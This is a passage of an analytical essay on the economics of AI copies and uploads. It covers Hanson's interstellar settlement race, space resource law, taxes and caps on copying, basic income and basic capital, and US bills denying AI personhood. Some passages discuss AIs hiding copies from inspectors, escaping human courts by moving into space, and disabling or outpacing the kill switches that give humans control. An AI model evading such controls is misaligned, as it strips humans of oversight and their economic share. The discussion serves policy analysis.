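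Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks people would fight back if growing industry were killing them, so he expects either relatively few deaths or human extinction.

### Competition among settlers

Distance might seem to offer a way out of competition, since a colony around another star has no neighbours. In Hanson's 1998 model the opposite happens. Settlers send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, grow, and launch seeds of their own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it. The number of new colonies that each colony founds is

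G = R / (C · A)

R is the wealth the colony has built up, C is the cost of launching one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey.

Suppose a colony can send out 1,000 seeds and ten survive. Some settlers could then leave earlier or fly further, accept heavier losses, and still found at least one colony each. They would pull ahead and claim the best oases. This continues until the fastest settlers at the frontier have only one survivor for every 1,000 seeds. Everything a colony produces then goes into speed, just as everything that copies earn in the valley goes into upkeep.

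Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, compares life at this frontier with that of wild plants, animals and most humans in history. He gave his assumptions at least a 5 percent chance of applying well to at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now. In the 1998 paper he likened the settlers to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Earth's owners would want the settlers to leave it alone, but its concentrated metals, plentiful water and nearby star make it look more like kindling.

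This kind of selection needs many generations of colonies. *Space races* notes that Hanson assumes short hops between stars, whereas ships that could travel very long distances would settle the same space in few generations. The first settlers' values would then matter more, and any rules they brought might last.

Hanson thought a strong government could prevent the race, but only if it acted in time. While the home system is growing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced ships to overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth there slows, it can no longer catch the fastest settlers.

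His model also implies that AIs that have settled other stars would gain little by coming back to conquer the Earth. Crossing between stars takes so many resources that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer than an invader would need, although long-range weapons might still destroy it. This defensive advantage would not protect the Earth from AIs in our own solar system, which would not have to make the crossing.

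### Who would own the new land

The law on space resources resembles Hanson's frontier more than a system of land titles. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon, asteroids or other parts of outer space as territory. The United States in 2015 and Luxembourg in 2017 passed laws that let companies own the resources they extract there, but not the asteroid or other body they mine. Owning land on Earth gives no claim to these resources.

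The income from the first mines and solar collectors in space will go to shareholders if companies build them, or to self-owning AIs if they get there first. Since new land brings its owners more rent, the early years of space industry could determine the human share of wealth for a very long time.

Even a tiny share of the Sun's output could make people very rich by today's standards, if they held it in roughly equal shares and nobody blocked the light. One percent of the output is about 22 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If humans kept only the Earth, they would have less than a billionth of the total, but that is still about 22 megawatts of sunlight for each of eight billion people, and a human body runs on 100 watts. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* thinks that a democratic humanity that stayed in power would protect that light, because most people will want to go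 on living on Earth in their own bodies.

Some people might prefer to keep the Earth by sending the AIs away. Hanson advised against separating uploads from humans, including by banishing them to space. AIs in orbit would depend less on human courts and banks, and would control the space between the Earth and the Sun.

Human claims would also be easier to enforce close to home. A court order sent from Earth would reach a mine in the asteroid belt within an hour, but it would take more than four years to reach Proxima Centauri. In an economy that doubles every 18 months, a colony there could grow to seven times its size before the order arrived.

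## Limits on copying and guaranteed shares for humans

Expansion into space would raise wages for long only if something limited the number of AI copies. Governments could try to limit copying, or they could leave it unrestricted and guarantee humans an income or a share of property.

### Taxing copies or banning them

Hanson expected voters to react badly to "machine-people" who competed for their jobs, and some governments to forbid copying. In 1994 he advised politicians under this pressure to tax copies instead and pay the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than with free copying, but faster than without copies.

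The table compares four rules, assuming that only five of the valley's 25 people own the land, in equal shares, and that everyone shares the proceeds of any tax. Where copies do the work, it leaves out the sack or two that a person could still earn by working alongside them.

| Rule | Copies | Income of each landless person (sacks) | Income of each landowner (sacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on copies, people farm by hand | 0 | 10 | 60 |
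| Free copying, no tax | 2,500 | 0 | 500 |
| Tax of 1 sack per copy | 625 | 25 | 275 |
| Free copying, 25 percent tax on rent | 2,500 | 25 | 400 |

The tax on copies leaves both groups better off than the ban, as Hanson claimed. But a 25% tax on land rent raises the same 625 sacks without reducing the harvest. A tax on copies is therefore a wasteful way to raise money, and makes most sense if the government also wants fewer copies.

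A cap of 625 copies would have the same effect as the tax if the government auctioned the permits, since each permit would sell for 1 sack a year. If it gave them to existing firms, those firms would keep the 625 sacks a year and the landless would get nothing.

Hanson saw that the government would also have to identify the losers. He noted that political systems have often failed to find deals that benefit everyone, and could well fail again.

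### Wage floors and hidden copies

A government could also set a minimum wage for copies. This wouldn't affect owned AI workers, because a firm doesn't pay wages to its own software. For self-owning copies, a minimum of 10 sacks, enough to feed a human, would cut the valley's workforce to 25, people and copies combined.

Hanson told io9 that the higher such a floor rose above the market wage, the more eagerly business people would evade it with hidden copies of themselves, and that stopping them might require draconian enforcement. In the valley, a hidden copy would cost 1 sack and produce about 10, so its owner would gain about 9. If inspectors caught one in a hundred hidden copies each year, the fine would have to exceed about 900 sacks to deter the owner. Under the 1-sack tax, a hidden copy would gain its owner only 1 sack, so a fine above 100 would be enough.

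Strict limits are also easier to undermine. With the floor in place, 25 hidden copies, 1 percent of the number that free copying would produce, would lower the value of the last worker's output from 10 sacks to about 7. Under the cap of 625, the same 25 copies would lower the wage by only 2 percent. Governments could therefore enforce a loose limit reasonably well, but a limit strict enough to protect human wages would need almost perfect enforcement.

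In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative proposals, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) accept that society would have to monitor privately owned computers. They suggest a digital inspector that has full access to a machine, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of the visit. Anyone could check the inspector's code if it were public. They add that cryptography might still make some things easier to hide. The inspectors would themselves be AIs, so the public would have to trust whoever built and ran them.

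Another problem is what to count. If a government charged a fee for each mind, an owner could run one mind 1,000 times faster and get the work of 1,000 copies for a single fee. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises the proposals as too anthropomorphic, and rules that count minds as if they were people are open to that objection. Charging for computing power would avoid the objection, but would also tax the computing used for weather forecasts and films.

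### What a new mind should start with

Limits on copying might be necessary even if nobody wanted to protect wages. Bostrom had pointed out that equal grants shrink as their recipients multiply, and Shulman and Bostrom apply this problem to a basic income. If 8 billion people each receive $30,000 a year and 8 trillion digital minds then qualify for equal shares of the same budget, each payment drops to about $30. A population of 8 billion copies that doubled every month would reach 8 trillion in ten months.

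Dividing money by need would not save humans, because the same sum might keep a digital mind alive for a year but a human for only a day. Bostrom and Shulman conclude in their later paper that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run".

To test whether limits on copying would be fair, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely restrict this, by issuing a limited number of permits or by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. If we would accept such rules for ourselves, we may apply them to digital minds who can reproduce as easily.

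A bond protects the public budget but does little to support wages. If a copy costs 1,000 dollars a year to run and investments earn 5 percent, its maker has to set aside 20,000 dollars for the interest to cover that cost. The maker keeps the money and the interest as long as the copy covers its own running costs, so a large firm would go on making copies until they earned only that much. If the law instead made the maker give the money to the copy, copying for profit would mostly stop. A bond can also turn out too small. If returns fell to 1 percent, the interest on 20,000 dollars would cover only a fifth of the copy's running costs.

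Claudio Zucca identifies a weakness in capital requirements for AIs that count as legal persons. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can split their business among many that each hold little money. When one of them causes harm, the victim can claim only what that entity has. A capital requirement on the parent company's whole operation would be harder to escape.

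### Countries that refuse to join

Any limit on copying gives an advantage to places without one. Hanson argued that without a world government or strong agreements, a ban would only delay the change, because some country would allow copying, and he expected that country to dominate the others soon. Suppose two economies start at the same size. One bans copying and grows by 3 percent a year, while the other allows it and doubles every 18 months, as in Hanson's 2001 model. After ten years the second is about 75 times larger.

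Hanson also thought delaying uploads would do harm, because hardware would keep getting cheaper during a ban. The first uploads could then run fast and copy themselves cheaply as soon as the ban ended, and billions of copies of a few dozen people might take almost every job. The more sudden transition would also raise the risk of war. This argument about inequality applies less well to designed AIs, because a few companies already own the leading systems. A delay would give governments time to spread that ownership.

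Citizens of a country with a cap could buy shares abroad. If they owned a twentieth of the larger economy's capital, and half of that economy's output went to capital, they would receive almost twice as much from abroad as they produced at home. This works only while foreign courts honour their shares. States that make the most advanced chips could also refuse to sell them to countries without limits, although the advantage would last only until others built their own chip factories.

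If every capable state joined a treaty, none could gain by staying outside it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement and copied exactly so that their commitment doesn't drift. Rival states could build one together, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other. Alternatively, the less advanced state could design the bot and the more advanced one inspect it, but this fails if the less advanced state can't design a capable enough bot. Organisations of loyal copies spread across several countries might also survive action by any single state.

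A single world authority could close the remaining havens for copying, although Hanson thought covert copying might continue. If that authority turned against human owners, it would be more dangerous to them than a leaky treaty, because no rival power could restrain it. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that exact copies of a loyal enforcer could uphold tyranny as reliably as minority rights.

### Korinek's three options

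Korinek listed three long-run policies in his 2018 slides, all aimed at the scarcity of things like land and energy. They protect what humans receive without limiting the number of machines.

The first is a regular subsistence income for humans, which might cost less as technology improves. In the valley it would take 250 sacks a year, a tenth of the rent. The state would have to collect the money every year and raise the payments whenever machines pushed up the price of food and housing.

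The second is a "human reservation", which would give humans restricted property rights. A ban on selling the land would stop families from giving it up for a tempting price. How much land people need depends on how much they trust others. If copies farmed the land and paid rent, two and a half of the valley's 25 fields would bring in enough to feed all 25 people. If people had to farm by hand and could not trade, they would need six and a quarter fields. The larger reservation would survive a collapse of contracts and banks, but someone would still have to keep the copies off it.

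The third option is to steer technological progress. Korinek's conditions for human survival suggest, for example, developing machines that run on resources people don't need or that depend on human work. Governments could encourage this through research funding and regulation, but a firm or country that ignored the guidance and built cheaper machines would gain an advantage over those that followed it.

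### Who controls the capital

Giving people money does not settle who owns the capital that produces it. Trammell and Ho's June 2026 Epoch AI essay, *Controlling the capital after AGI*, ranks the main redistribution schemes by how much control over capital they give citizens. The table's last column adds what each scheme relies on.

| Scheme | What citizens receive | Who controls the capital | What has to keep working |
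|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | Private owners | Generosity among the rich |
| Universal basic income | Cash | Private owners, subject to taxes and laws | A state willing to tax and pay every year |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from a public fund | The state, as a shareholder | A state that manages the fund for its citizens |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Citizens, as shareholders | Courts that uphold shareholders' rights |
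| Basic capital with kill switches | Equipment they can shut down | Citizens, directly | Switches that nobody can disable first |

Trammell and Ho also mention universal basic services, such as free food and housing, which give people more security than choice. Sovereign funds and individual shares have an advantage over taxes when firms can move, because owners still receive dividends after a firm moves, while a government may no longer be able to tax it.

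People could use a basic income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might provide the shares instead. Many people might save too little because they expect the payments to last. Concentrated ownership could threaten everyone else, for example if the richest owners controlled armies of drones. A large public fund could also buy into private firms that small savers can't invest in.

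The comparison leaves out how the state raises the money, so it assumes, for every scheme except philanthropy, that the state can still tax or buy out the owners of AI. The state would need that power mainly once to provide basic capital, but indefinitely to provide a basic income.

A kill switch lets citizens strike even if they have no jobs. In the valley, where a revolt is worthwhile only if it destroys less than the owners receive, switches that could stop 30 percent of the harvest would let each landowner keep about 60 sacks under the threat of revolt. Threatening to pause a machine is more believable than threatening to wreck it, because the switch's owner loses only some income by pausing it. But AIs might maintain the switches, and an em that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human would have over 16 minutes of its own time for every second the switch's owner hesitated. Trammell and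 Ho acknowledge that badly designed switches on critical infrastructure would carry immense risks.

#### Whether the state would keep paying

The usual objection to a basic income is that a state may stop serving citizens whose work it no longer needs, a concern Kulveit and colleagues raised about institutions in general. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also predicts that AI that replaces labour will entrench whoever already holds power.

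Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people whose labour employers don't value. They explain this support as a stable arrangement among taxpayers that doesn't require the recipients to work. If one rich person cheats, the others pay for the courts that punish him, and they keep paying because anyone who stopped would be punished too.

However, the same reasoning would make philanthropy safe, as Trammell and Ho point out, and nobody proposes to rely on philanthropy. A shock or a new bargain among the rich could end either one. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* predicts that established democracies will keep redistributing for at least a while, and says even very small transfers might be enough in a very rich world. But Pueyo's point about rising food prices applies here too.

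### What the law says about AI property

So far, legislators have mostly tried to stop AIs from owning anything. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 American states since 2022 that would deny AI systems legal personhood. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such laws. Tennessee's governor signed its law in April 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026). In September a Kentucky legislator announced a similar proposal (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

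*H. B. No. 469*, a bill from the Ohio General Assembly's 2025–2026 session, would bar AIs from owning land, intellectual property, financial accounts or digital assets. Everything an AI generated would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026) describes a Missouri bill with a similar ban on property. Both bills concern the legal status of AIs and do not limit how many copies a firm may run.

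Laws and bills that deny AIs legal personhood match Korinek's first condition, that AIs have no property rights, but they may be hard to enforce. Under Ohio's bill, the money in an agent's cryptocurrency wallet would belong to a person, but the agent could still hold the key and spend the money. According to AI Frontiers, the laws already passed do not address whether AIs may run a corporation, which is a legal person and can own almost anything. The Ohio and Missouri bills would bar AIs from serving as directors or managers, but a human director could approve whatever an AI recommended. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) opposes AI personhood altogether, and its recommendations include control by natural persons.

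AI Frontiers considers broad bans premature. Ownership might give an AI a reason to obey the law, because a court could take its assets away. But an AI could also use property rights to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense. AI Frontiers suggests narrower bans, for instance on AI voting or access to the stock market.

The bans have no expiry date, but they are ordinary statutes, so a later legislature can repeal them at any time. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises the lack of an expiry date and proposes that legislators reconsider the bans after ten years.

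### Settling the shares early

Any guarantee that humans write now may one day depend on AI-run courts, police and ministries. Trammell and Ho propose acting before the politically feasible options start to shrink. While humans still control governments and own nearly everything, they can distribute shares widely, write the rules into constitutions and decide what AIs are trained to value.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that an early compromise would require little sacrifice from either side. Humans could receive 0.01 percent of resources and digital minds the rest. Someone who cared only about total welfare would find this about 99.99 percent as good as giving digital minds everything, and humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as having everything, because the economy would be so large. But the economy would first have to grow that large. In the valley, 0.01 percent of the harvest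 is half a sack, and the harvest would have to grow 500-fold before that share could feed 25 people. In their 2023 list, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively argue for a much larger share, such as 10 percent of all accessible resources and wealth, spread broadly among living humans.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to preserve the bargain after humans lose power, including when they design their successors. Such a population would need no outside enforcer. They ask whether it is wrong to build minds that will consent, since many people would object to engineering children's loyalties. They answer that programmers have to give an AI some preferences anyway, and could add respect for humans lightly enough not to cause inner conflict. In practice, the training would have to work, and minds with weaker loyalties must not multiply faster.

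Bostrom and Shulman also warn against making too many specific, permanent choices early, since people might get them wrong and lose the will to reverse them. Early allocation conflicts with this advice unless the rules fix only the essentials. A law could guarantee humans a tenth of all rent and leave later generations to decide how to divide and spend it. In the valley, this share starts at 250 sacks, just enough for 25 people. If better technology doubled the harvest from any given workforce, the number of copies and the rent would both quadruple, and the tenth would be worth 1,000 sacks. A fixed guarantee of 250 sacks would still feed 25 people, but the copies would gain much less by breaking the promise.
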